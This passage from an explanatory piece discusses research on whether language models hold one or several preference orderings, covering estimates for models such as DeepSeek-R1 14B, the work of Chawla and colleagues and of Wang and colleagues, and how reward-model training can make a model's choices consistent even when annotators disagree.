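| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |

The estimate was 2.6 orderings in data from people who had judged the same kind of dilemma. The estimates close to 5 are less reliable because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may contain many perspectives because it learned from authors and annotators with incompatible values. But cities have only one correct order by population, so a model that uses five orderings to rank them is probably estimating population from different clues. Its several orderings of people to sacrifice might have a similar cause, so they may not reflect incompatible values.

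Their findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because choices without cycles can still come from several orderings. If a model ranks A, B, C 60% of the time and C, B, A the rest, its most frequent choices form the ordering A, B, C. But a user who asks once has a 40% chance of getting an answer based on the opposite ranking.

Even a perfectly coherent model would not show that human values are coherent, because training on a reward model's scores can make a system's choices consistent however much the annotators disagreed. Developers could even use the 100 people in the 55-to-45 profile to train two coherent systems that rank different options first, by taking majority votes before training one system but not the other.

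A model can also have coherent preferences about things that have little to do with human values. Wang and colleagues found that models preferred technical work to real estate work, and the researchers see no obvious reason for this in how developers trained the models. All 20 models had similar preferences between kinds of question, but they may have learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence that people agree.
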